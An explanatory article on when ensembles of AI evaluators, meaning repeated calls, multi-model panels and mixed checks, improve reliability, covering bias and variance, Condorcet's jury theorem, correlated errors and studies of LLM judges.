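# When ensembles of evaluators improve the reliability of AI outputs

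## Evaluators, panels and what reliability means

An evaluator is anything that judges the output of an AI system, such as a test program that runs code a model wrote, a person who reads a model's medical advice, or a model that grades another model's essay. Developers use evaluators to compare models and to stop bad outputs before they reach a user. AI systems produce far more than people have time to read, so language models now do much of this checking, but they make mistakes. A common remedy is to use an ensemble, which combines several verdicts on the same output into one. The combined verdict is sometimes much more accurate than a single one, but sometimes it is no different and costs several times as much. Whether an ensemble helps depends mostly on what kind of mistakes the evaluators make and whether they make them on the same outputs.

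### Kinds of evaluator and forms of verdict

Anthropic's developer guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sorts evaluators into code, models and people. Code compares strings, runs unit tests or inspects the state of a database. It is fast, cheap and repeatable, but it marks valid answers wrong when nobody anticipated them. In one example from the guide, Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy during a flight-booking benchmark. The benchmark counted the attempt as a failure, although the model had found the user a better solution.

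A language model used as an evaluator, which researchers usually call a judge, assesses the output against written criteria. It can evaluate free text, but it costs more than code-based checks, its verdicts can vary from one call to the next, and it needs to be calibrated against human judgments. Reward models, which are trained to score a response's quality with a single number, also belong in this group. Human experts usually set the standard, but they are slow and expensive.

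An evaluator's verdict can be a pass or fail, a score, or a choice between two outputs. These forms are only partly interchangeable. A score can be turned into a pass or fail by setting a pass mark, and a checklist of yes-or-no verdicts can be added up into a score. Choosing between two outputs is often easier than scoring them, but the choice doesn't show whether either output is good.

### Repeated calls, panels and mixed checks

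People use the word "ensemble" for arrangements that have little in common beyond producing more than one verdict.

Repeated calls give the same evaluator the same output several times. The grades can differ because a language model picks its words partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature. *Model Grading*, part of the documentation for a testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that grades for borderline answers can change from run to run under the usual default settings. Setting the temperature to zero reduces this variation but does not always remove it.

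In a panel, different evaluators, typically models from different companies, assess the same output. The UK AISI framework accepts a list of models, has each grade the output independently, and returns the grade that more than half of them gave.

Mixed checks combine different kinds of evaluators, each of which examines something different. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that must fix a login flaw triggered by an empty password. Unit tests try the empty password, analysis tools scan the code, another check looks for the blocked attempt in the security log, and a language model grades the quality of the code. OpenAI's *Grader Models* and UK AISI's *Multiple Scorers* both document tools that combine the results of several evaluators into one score.

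These arrangements protect against different failures. Repeated calls can only average out one evaluator's random variation. A panel can also cancel out one model's peculiarities, to the extent that the other models don't share them. Mixed checks can catch errors that don't show in the text. For example, an agent may say it has booked a flight when the airline's database has no reservation, and adding more evaluators who read only the conversation would not reveal the error.

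### Being right, agreeing and repeating oneself

Here, an evaluator is reliable to the extent that its verdicts match a reference label, the verdict that the tester treats as correct, such as the majority view of human experts or the result of an exact check. Researchers who take their statistics from psychological testing instead use "reliability" for consistency and "validity" for being right, and *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) counts accuracy, agreement, bias probes, error correlation and the quality of logs all as proxies for reliability. The choice of word matters less than the distinction, because an evaluator can be perfectly consistent without being correct. For example, an evaluator that passes every output is perfectly repeatable and agrees perfectly with any other that does the same, but it never catches an error.

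Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models' confidence tracks their correctness on science questions in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*. The models answered in long free text, so a language model had to read each response and extract its conclusion about whether a given answer option was correct. To check whether the choice of extracting model mattered, they gave the same 10,000 responses to Ministral-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-30B. All three returned the same verdict on 9,774 responses (97.74%).

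With yes-or-no verdicts, the majority of three evaluators can differ from one of its members only where the three split, which they did in 226 cases. The panel's accuracy is therefore within 2.26 percentage points of each member's, however accurate that member is. Müller and colleagues concluded that a panel would not have meaningfully changed their findings, and the arithmetic largely supports this.

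The 97.74% agreement rate does not establish that the 9,774 unanimous verdicts are right. Müller and colleagues report no comparison of the three readers with a reference label, and if all three misread a hedged conclusion in the same way, the agreement would be just as high. The task was also easy, since the readers had to find a conclusion, not decide whether it was true. And one of the readers, Llama-3.3-70B, had written the responses. Most of the verdicts are probably correct, because language models are good at extracting stated conclusions, but the evidence for that does not come from the agreement rate.

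Where testers do have reference labels, the gap can be substantial. *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether language models comply with norms of research integrity, used two evaluators that gave the same decision in 96.3% of 20,548 cases. On an audit sample of about 1,000 responses, one of them matched the majority of three human annotators 90.8% of the time and the other 91.5%. So the evaluators erred on 9.2% and 8.5% of cases while differing on only 3.7%. If the audit's rates carry over to the full set, both must have been wrong together on at least 7% of cases, whereas independent errors at those rates would coincide on less than 1%. (Some of these "errors" are probably cases on which reasonable people differ: the three annotators were unanimous only 88.3% of the time.)

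A starker example comes from *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), in which three models decided which side should win in real court cases. Two were right slightly more than half the time and the third did worse, yet every pair of models agreed with each other more often than with the court. One explanation offered in the paper is that the five-paragraph summaries the models read may have tilted each case towards one side. Evaluators that read the same slanted summary will tend to err in the same direction, however different the models are. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) similarly found that three models grading legal reasoning agreed with each other far more than the human annotators did, but their grades did not track the human grades.

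Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, examined whether three statistics from educational testing theory could measure a judge's correctness from its verdicts alone. Zhu built 210 short science answers, each paired with a ten-item checklist, so that the correct verdict on every item was known by construction, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade them. On the 180 answers with usable verdicts, KR-20, a standard coefficient of internal consistency, was 0.5223 for Haiku's verdicts and 0.5231 for the error-free labels. Haiku erred on 4.72% of items, but a perfect grader would have scored almost the same. The coefficient mostly describes the test set. In simulations that held the error rate fixed, Zhu could move it from 0.01 to 0.68 just by changing how much the answers differed in quality.

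Reference labels are therefore unavoidable, and somebody has to choose them. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated separately on four qualities. One language model's scores correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.43 to 0.61, depending on the quality, and with the crowdworkers' at 0.03 to 0.07. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores move together exactly, and 0 means no linear relation.) Each crowdworker's ratings correlated with the average of the other four at about 0.62, so the crowdworkers were consistently rating something, but not what the experts were rating. The experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the model did, and a model 64 times larger than the smallest one tested came no closer to the crowd. A claim that an evaluator "agrees with humans"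 therefore needs to specify which humans.

### Misses, false alarms, bias and variance

An evaluator can err by accepting a bad output (a miss) or rejecting a good one (a false alarm). Overall accuracy combines the two, so it can hide an evaluator's tendency to make one error more than the other. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a 4.72% error rate in Zhu's test, and almost all of its errors were misses. It credited 10.4% of the checklist items that an answer lacked and denied credit for 0.1% of those that it contained. A team that used these scores to decide which answers pass would accept more than it should and rarely reject a good one.

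The problem is worst where bad outputs are rare. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested whether language models could replace people in checking BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence is supposed to be grammatical and the other not. A panel that combined three model verdicts agreed with the human majority on 94.9% of pairs, compared with 93.4% for a panel of five people. But the human judges found only about 5.5% of the pairs faulty, so a checker that approved everything would have scored around 94.5%. Despite its higher agreement, the model panel was much worse at finding faulty pairs. It flagged 1.7% of all pairs and caught about one in nine of the faulty ones, while the five people caught 44% of them but raised more false alarms.

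Bias and variance are a different division, and the one that matters most for ensembles. Variance is how much an evaluator's verdicts on the same output scatter around their own average. Bias is how far that average lies from the reference label. For scores there is an exact formula. If an evaluator's average score for an output is $m$, its variance is $s^2$ and the reference score is $r$, then the expected squared error of the mean of $n$ independent calls is

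$$(m - r)^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}.$$

Suppose an answer deserves a 6, and an evaluator gives it 7 on average with a variance of 1. A single call has an expected squared error of 2. Averaging four calls reduces the error to 1.25, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 1.01. More calls can't bring it below 1, because averaging doesn't reduce the evaluator's one-point bias. Majority voting doesn't remove bias from pass-or-fail verdicts either, and it can make the result worse. If an evaluator passes a bad output on 60% of calls, a single call has a 40% chance of catching the fault, but the majority of a hundred calls will almost always pass it.

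A whole panel can be biased too, because pooling evaluators that err in the same direction preserves the bias. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, deleted the second half of the user's last message in medical conversations and asked whether the models' replies acknowledged that information was missing. Four evaluators from four companies graded the replies, and physicians labelled 50 of them. Measured against the physicians' majority view, every evaluator erred mostly towards leniency. The most lenient made 16 lenient errors and 1 strict one, and the most balanced made 10 and 4. All four evaluators passed the same 31 of the 50 replies, but the stricter of two independent clinicians rejected 8 of those 31. The sample is small and the two clinicians agreed on only 74% of replies, so the size of the bias is uncertain, though its direction is less so, at least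 against the stricter clinician.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The formal case for using several evaluators goes back to 1785 and the French mathematician Condorcet. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* sets out, Condorcet's was the first of a family of theorems that relate the size of a group to the quality of its decisions. It needs the following premises:

- There are two options, and one of them is correct.
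- Each voter picks the correct option with the same probability $p$, which is greater than one half.
- The voters' errors are independent, so that knowing that one voter is wrong tells you nothing about the others.
- Everybody votes, and the majority decides.

Spiekermann's *Jury theorems* distinguishes two conclusions of these theorems. The first is that larger groups are more likely to be right than smaller ones, and the second is that the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows.

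For three voters who are each right 70% of the time, the calculation fits on a line. All three are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. The general formula for an odd number $n$ of voters adds up the probabilities of every possible correct majority:

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

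| Accuracy of each voter | 3 voters | 5 voters | 9 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 90.1% |
| 55% | 57.5% | 59.3% | 62.1% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 26.7% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% | 9.9% |

The theorem reverses when each voter's probability $p$ of being right is below one half, and adding voters then makes the majority less likely to be right. When two voters join an odd-sized group, they can change the result only if it was decided by one vote. Given such a close vote, the probability that the majority was wrong and the new voters correct it is $(1-p)p^2$, and the probability that it was right and they overturn it is $p(1-p)^2$. The first probability is larger only when $p$ is above one half, so the turning point is exactly one half.

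The theorem's percentages are averages over all the ways a vote can split, so a particular vote may deserve more or less trust. Under the same premises, *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that a majority with a lead of $d$ votes is right as $1/(1 + ((1-p)/p)^d)$. Fourteen advisers at 70% accuracy are right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when they split eight to six. For three voters at 70%, the formula gives 92.7% for a unanimous verdict and exactly 70% for a two-to-one split, because two opposing votes cancel and leave one. The panel's whole gain over a single voter therefore comes from the unanimous cases, provided that the errors are independent.

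Evaluators with an average accuracy of 70% may also be more accurate on some outputs than on others. Suppose they are right 90% of the time on six outputs in ten and 40% of the time on the harder four, which still averages 70%. Even if they vote independently on each output, a majority vote is right only 72.4% of the time with three evaluators, 72.2% with five and 70.6% with nine. As more are added, accuracy falls towards 60%, because the panel becomes almost always right on the easy outputs and almost always wrong on the hard ones. The evaluators' errors concentrate on the same outputs, so they are not independent across the whole set. This is again bias, at the level of individual outputs, and it seems a more natural picture of language models than a 70% chance of being right on every question.

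### What the theorem leaves open

Whether AI evaluators are close to independent is an empirical question. It matters because correlated errors can erode the advantage of a majority vote or even reverse it, as *Bridging Dependence* (2026) notes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), as its title suggests, describes a real panel of nine judges that was worth only about two independent votes.

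The assumption of equal accuracy is a second problem. If all voters are equally accurate, a panel that beats one of them also beats the best of them, but real models differ in accuracy. Three independent evaluators with accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60% reach 79.2% by majority vote, so using the first alone would be better. Weighting the votes or using a rule other than the majority might help, especially where a miss does more harm than a false alarm, since Condorcet's calculation treats the two errors as equal.

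Evaluators also do not always vote. In Zhu's test, the software could not parse 30 of 210 gradings, and in *SciIntBench* one of the two models gave no valid judgment on 24 of 997 audited responses. Somebody has to decide how to treat a missing vote. The theorem also leaves out the cost of each vote, so a developer cannot use it to decide whether going from 83.7% to 90.1% justifies four more calls for every output. It takes $p$ as given, but in practice developers have to estimate $p$ by testing evaluators against reference labels, on outputs like those the evaluators will judge in use. That estimate may stop holding once the provider updates a model.

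## Asking one evaluator several times

Calling the same evaluator several times is the simplest ensemble because it needs no second model or new prompt. It helps only to the extent that the evaluator's mistakes vary between calls, so the source and size of that variation matter.

### Why the same output gets different verdicts

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. Many evaluators write a short explanation before their score, so a single verdict can involve a hundred or more draws, and an early draw can influence everything that follows. An explanation that happens to start by mentioning a flaw in the output may end in a lower score than one that starts with a strength.

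At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token, but its output can still vary between runs. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this variation to the way servers process requests in batches. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. The order depends on how many requests the server is handling, which a user can't see or control. If two tokens are almost equally likely, the rounding can change which one the software picks.

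The company sent the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman to a Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the rounding, all 1,000 responses were identical, but generation was slower (42 seconds instead of 26 in a separate speed test).

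### How often verdicts change

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open-weight models three times each on the same evaluation tasks, with the same prompts and settings. One task was MT-Bench, where the evaluator reads two chatbots' conversations and names the better one or declares a tie. Qwen 3, the most consistent of the three, gave the same verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. On SummaC, where the evaluator decides whether a summary is consistent with its source, the models' agreement with themselves ranged from 0.33 for Llama 3.1 to 0.79 for Qwen 3. (The measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.)

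Newer models seem to change their verdicts less often, at least under milder conditions. *Jagged Judges* (2026) reports that frontier models changed 2–9% of their verdicts when the same question was repeated at temperature zero or with a random string added to the prompt.

Verdicts are much less stable for some pairs of responses than for others, which averages like these don't show. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of responses 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that pair, but the median was 4% for one model and 6% for the other. About three pairs in ten got the same verdict every time, while eight of the 29 had more than 20% of verdicts differ from the majority for each model. Yagubyan chose responses of similar quality, so the average is probably too high for everyday comparisons. The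 experiment also shuffled which response came first, so some verdicts may have changed because of the order.

### What averaging removes

The earlier formula for the expected squared error of an average follows from splitting the error into two parts. With $m$ again for the evaluator's average score for an output, $s^2$ for its variance and $r$ for the reference score, the error of the average $\bar{y}$ of $k$ calls is:

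$$\bar{y} - r = (\bar{y} - m) + (m - r)$$

The first part is random and averages out to zero, and the second is the same every time. When the sum is squared, the cross term therefore has an expected value of zero, which leaves

$$E[(\bar{y} - r)^2] = (m - r)^2 + E[(\bar{y} - m)^2] = (m - r)^2 + \frac{s^2}{k}.$$

The last step holds because the variances of independent calls add. The sum of $k$ calls has variance $ks^2$, and dividing the sum by $k$ divides its variance by $k^2$, which leaves $s^2/k$. Averaging three calls therefore removes two thirds of the variance, and averaging eight removes seven eighths. A developer can estimate $s^2$ by repeating calls but needs reference labels to estimate the bias, so it is easier to show that repetition has made an evaluator more consistent than to show that it has made it more accurate.

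Yagubyan's recommendation is based on how many calls it takes for an evaluator's verdict to settle, which doesn't show whether the verdict is correct. The majority verdict from 11 calls matched the majority verdict from all 50 with 95% probability on average, and the most variable questions needed 15 calls.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a pre-registered study of essay scoring, concludes that repeating an evaluation makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove its bias. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 instead of zero accounted for 38–100% of the variance between repeated scores, depending on the model. But it changed none of the 11 models' mean scores by more than 9 points out of 1,000, so each model stayed about as severe or lenient as before. On three of the four essay sets, the best model came no closer to the reference scores than two trained human raters came to each other.

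Setting the temperature to zero reduces noise, as averaging does, but it makes the evaluator use its most likely wording, which may not lead to its average verdict. On SummaC, a majority vote of three runs was more accurate than the average single run for each of the three models Haldar and Hockenmaier tested, by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points. Turning off random sampling gave slightly lower accuracy than a single random run.

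### Eight calls on RewardBench 2

*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) contains the most detailed test of repeated calls with recent models. It uses 1,753 examples from the benchmark *RewardBench 2* (2025), covering factual accuracy, relevance, mathematics, following precise instructions and safety. Each example has a prompt and four responses, only one of them correct, so guessing gets 25%. Lail and Markham left out a subset of the benchmark with several correct answers.

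The evaluator read each response separately, wrote a short explanation and gave a whole-number score from 1 to 10. Lail and Markham repeated this up to eight times per response at temperature 1, with the models' extended reasoning switched off, and averaged the scores. The evaluator got an example right only if the correct response had a higher average than every other response, so a tie for first place counted as wrong.

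| Model | 1 call | 2 calls | 3 calls | 4 calls | 5 calls | 6 calls | 7 calls | 8 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 77.3% | 78.4% | 79.4% | 80.1% | 80.9% | 81.4% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.8% | 73.0% | 74.8% | 76.8% | 77.1% | 77.7% | 78.6% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.3% | 60.8% | 65.4% | 68.1% | 69.6% | 70.0% | 70.9% | 71.4% |

The largest model gained 9.8 points and the smallest 19.1. The uncertainty from the choice of examples is about two points either way, so these gains are far too large to be due to chance. Eight calls cost only five times as much as one because a single request can return eight verdicts and the provider charges for the input once. Eight calls to the mini model cost 1.2 times as much as one call to the full model and were 7.5 points more accurate.

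The pattern held for Anthropic's models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 72.3% with one call to 82.7% with eight. The best result in the study, 85.8%, came from eight calls to the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 with an improved prompt. Lail and Markham call this a 13.5-point gain, but the baseline is a single call to Sonnet, so the figure combines the effects of repetition, a different model and a different prompt.

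Lail and Markham improved the prompt by adding one sentence of criteria for each category, which they wrote before collecting any data. For mathematics, they told the evaluator to focus on whether the steps were valid and the final answer accurate. With a single call to GPT-5.4, the extra sentence added 3.0 points overall and 12 points in mathematics, at almost no cost. With eight calls, it added 2.1 points, bringing the total to 83.6%. The spread of repeated scores for the same response hardly changed, so the sentence probably worked by shifting the evaluator's average scores, which repetition can't do.

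Lail and Markham also compared the mini model's choices with those the full model made after eight calls. The two models picked the same winner on 65.1% of examples when the mini model had one call, 77.5% when it had five and 78.7% when it had eight, so agreement had nearly leveled off by then. Lail and Markham leave open whether the remaining disagreement is systematic or is noise that eight calls failed to remove. Comparing two separate sets of eight full-model calls with each other would help to settle this. If both sets gave the same winner on, say, 95% of examples, most of the gap between the models would be systematic, and further calls to the mini model would not close it.

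### How much of the gain is tie-breaking

With whole-number scores from 1 to 10, good responses often get the same score. With a single call to GPT-5.4, 20.4% of examples ended in a tie. Averaging eight calls reduced this to 4.5%. Since ties counted as wrong, some of the gain in accuracy may come from the finer scale that averaging creates rather than from better judgment.

With one call, the evaluator chose the right response on 71.7% of examples, chose a wrong one on 7.9%, and tied on the remaining 20.4%, meaning that two or more responses shared the top score. With eight calls, it was right on 81.5%, wrong on 14.0% and tied on 4.5%. Ties therefore fell by 15.9 points, while correct choices rose by 9.8 and wrong ones by 6.1. When the evaluator did pick a single winner, it was right 90% of the time with one call and 85% with eight. This drop doesn't mean that repetition made the evaluator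 worse, because the examples that had been tied were presumably the hard ones.

Breaking ties at random is the fairer baseline, because anyone who has to pick one of four responses can do it without extra calls. If a random pick among the tied responses is right half the time, a single call reaches 81.9% and eight calls reach 83.8%, so the gain shrinks from 9.8 points to about 2. Half is the best case, since it requires every tie to be between the correct response and one other. If a random pick is right a third of the time, the gain is 4.5 points. Either way, more than half of the reported gain for the largest model comes from counting ties as wrong. Going from one call to two accounts for 5.6 of the 9.8 points and first makes half-point scores possible, which fits this explanation.

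Pass-or-fail verdicts offer a cleaner test because an odd number of them can't tie. In *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy*, Frohn (2026) used the same three GPT-5.4 models, again at temperature 1 with reasoning off, to judge whether high-school students had met specific criteria in 900 conversations about mathematics. The reference labels were the majority verdicts of three trained people. For the largest model, GPT-5.4, agreement with these labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect and 0 is chance level), rose from 0.701 with one call to 0.714 with seven. The two smaller models and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each gained at most 0.02, and the overall effect was not statistically significant.

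In Frohn's data, repeated calls to the same model agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.89 to 0.97, so there was little noise to remove, and most of the models' disagreement with people persisted from call to call. Letting GPT-5.4 reason briefly before answering raised its agreement with people to a kappa of 0.760 in a single call, a larger improvement than seven calls had produced, but the two smaller models got worse with the same setting.

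Repeated calls therefore seem to help most when the evaluator has to rank candidates of similar quality on a coarse scale. The evidence suggests that they add little when a recent model answers a clear yes-or-no question.

### Reading the average from a single call

If the benefit comes from a finer score, one call may be enough to get it. The model computes a probability for every possible score before the software draws the token for the score. The mean of the scores, weighted by these probabilities, is the number that the average of many calls would approach. Suppose the probabilities for one response are 20% for a 6, 50% for a 7 and 30% for an 8, and for another they are 40%, 50% and 10%. The most likely score is 7 for both, but the means are 7.1 and 6.7.

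Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the mean score with the most likely score on pairs of responses with known human preferences. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons across models, datasets and prompts. Ties earned half a point, which is what a coin toss would earn on average. Even so, using the mean raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the first RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0% when it scored responses without an explanation. The most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs, and the mean chose correctly on 72% of those. Compared with a coin toss, this adds 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 points, which is nearly the whole gain. Small differences between means therefore carry information about quality, and a developer with access to the probabilities can get it from a single call.

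The method works less well when the evaluator writes an explanation before giving a score. The probabilities then cluster around the score that follows from that one line of reasoning. For GPT-4o, explaining first cut the average standard deviation of the scores from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. Repeated calls can sample other lines of reasoning, which the probabilities after a single explanation don't reflect. Repeated calls may therefore still help when the evaluator has to work through a proof before judging it.

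### More outputs or more calls

So far the aim has been to get the verdict on one output right. Often a developer only wants an average, such as the share of a chatbot's replies that are acceptable. Noise in individual verdicts then matters much less, because it also averages out across outputs. If the developer samples $n$ outputs at random and has the evaluator judge each of them $k$ times, the variance of the overall average is

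$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_c^2}{nk},$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between outputs (some are better than others) and $\sigma_c^2$ is the variance between calls on the same output. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derived this formula for a model that answers each benchmark question several times, and the same algebra applies to an evaluator's calls. The second term depends only on the total number of calls, $nk$. With a fixed budget of calls, spreading them over more outputs leaves that term unchanged and shrinks the first.

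For example, suppose an evaluator passes 80% of outputs, and two calls on the same output disagree 8% of the time. The call variance is half the disagreement rate, or 0.04. The total variance of the yes-or-no verdict is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the variance between outputs is 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12.

| Design | Calls | Standard error of the pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 outputs, 1 call each | 200 | 2.8 points |
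| 200 outputs, 3 calls each | 600 | 2.6 points |
| 600 outputs, 1 call each | 600 | 1.6 points |

Tripling the calls on the same 200 outputs barely improves the estimate, and even unlimited calls would only reduce the standard error to 2.4 points.

The comparison assumes that producing a new output costs nothing. If it costs as much as $c$ calls, the best number of calls per output is $\sqrt{c\,\sigma_c^2/\sigma_b^2}$. In the example, three calls per output are best when producing an output costs as much as 27 calls, which is plausible for an agent that works for an hour. Even then, three calls per output give only about 11% less variance than one call per output at the same total cost.

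*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) considers how to divide a fixed number of model calls on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that needs no evaluator model. Differences between questions accounted for 80% of the variance, so the paper's planning method allocated calls to new questions first, then to differently worded prompts once the available questions ran out.

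Repetition is more useful for comparing two systems on the same questions. Similar systems tend to find the same questions hard, so much of the variation between questions cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The remaining variation comes mostly from the randomness of each answer. Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both sources of variation for many pairs of models and found that this randomness was usually the larger. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest difference a paired comparison could detect was about 8 points with one answer per problem, and 2–4 points when averaging over many answers. Wang's result involved repeating the systems' answers, and repeating only an evaluator's verdicts would not reduce the randomness of those answers.

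Averaging over more outputs or more calls does not remove an evaluator's bias. When two systems are compared, the bias cancels if the evaluator is equally lenient towards both, but a preference for one system's style stays in the result however many outputs the evaluator judges. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) treats this preference as a separate source of variance in benchmark scores and shows that only adding different evaluators reduces it, to the extent that they don't share the preference.

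## When different evaluators make the same mistakes

AI companies train their models on overlapping text with similar methods, so the models are likely to make some of the same mistakes. On the tasks researchers have measured, the mistakes overlapped so much that panels of nine and even 32 language models were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

### What independence means

Condorcet's theorem assumes that one voter's error reveals nothing about the others'. If $A$ and $B$ are the events that the first and the second evaluator err on an output drawn at random from some set, independence means

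$$P(B \mid A) = P(B), \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B).$$

If two evaluators each err on 30% of outputs and their errors are independent, both would err on 9% of outputs. Independence depends on the set of outputs, because evaluators that err independently on poems may err on the same proofs.

Models from different companies can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on the same multiple-choice questions. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 both got about 22% of the questions wrong, and they chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Neither company has announced a connection between the two models.

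Frequent disagreement doesn't show that two evaluators err independently, because less accurate evaluators can disagree more often. With yes-or-no verdicts, two evaluators disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. Two independent evaluators with 90% accuracy disagree on 18% of outputs. If two evaluators with 70% accuracy disagree on 30% of outputs, they are both wrong on 15%, compared with 9% if their errors were independent.

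Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called error consistency, which corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement $c_{obs}$ with the agreement $c_{exp}$ that two independent evaluators with accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$ would reach:

$$\frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}, \qquad c_{exp} = a_1 a_2 + (1 - a_1)(1 - a_2).$$

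The pair with 90% accuracy scores 0. The pair with 70% accuracy agrees on 70% of outputs, compared with an expected 58%, so it scores 0.12 / 0.42, or about 0.29.

Independent errors are a convenient reference point for calculations, but a panel does better when its evaluators' errors don't overlap. If three evaluators each erred on a different 30% of the outputs, no output would get two wrong votes, and the majority would always be right.

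### How uneven difficulty creates shared errors

As an earlier example showed, when some outputs are harder than others, evaluators' errors coincide even if the evaluators share no training data or design. For a more extreme case, suppose every evaluator is right 85% of the time on 80% of outputs and 10% of the time on the rest, so each is right on 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 70% of outputs overall. Suppose also that they err independently on any given output.

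| Accuracy of the majority | 3 evaluators | 5 evaluators | 9 evaluators | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors independent across the whole set | 78.4% | 83.7% | 90.1% | 100% |
| Difficulty uneven, as in the example | 75.7% | 78.0% | 79.6% | 80% |

Suppose each evaluator has a 15% chance of being wrong on 80% of outputs and a 90% chance on the other 20%, with errors independent within each group. A majority vote among these evaluators can't exceed 80% accuracy, however many of them vote. Any two are both wrong on 0.8 × 0.15² + 0.2 × 0.90² = 18% of outputs, twice the 9% expected if their errors were independent across all outputs.

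Eckhardt and Lee worked out the general rule in 1985 for programs that separate teams write to do the same job. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input $x$. The probability that two such programs both fail on a random input is

$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

The first term is the value we would get if the evaluators' errors were independent. The second is the variance of difficulty across inputs, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. In the example above, both terms are 0.09.

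The rule assumes that the same inputs are hard for all the programs. If two kinds of evaluator have different difficulty profiles $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, their covariance replaces the variance, and it can be negative. A unit test and a language model may therefore share fewer errors than two independent evaluators would, if each does well on the inputs where the other does poorly.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

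Eckhardt and Lee wrote about N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification, and a computer runs every version and takes the majority output. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and notes that language models have now made extra versions cheap. Extra versions were expensive in the 1980s, but engineers paid for them in safety-critical systems because they assumed that independently written programs would fail independently.

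Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, used 27 programs to test the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote 18, without discussing the task. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. After a program passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a reference program that had already undergone several million tests.

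Six of the programs never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99.03% of tests. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 of the million tests. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those tests eight programs failed at once. Programs from different locations also failed together. One Virginia program failed 2,297 times and one Irvine program 936 times. Independent failures would have coincided about twice, but these two programs failed together 325 times.

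Some of the shared faults came from the same gaps in the programmers' knowledge. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically equivalent but can give wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as others.

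Knight and Leveson concluded that voting may be less reliable than calculations based on independent failures predict, but not that it is useless. They also pointed out that the reason the programs fail together doesn't matter to somebody who relies on the vote.

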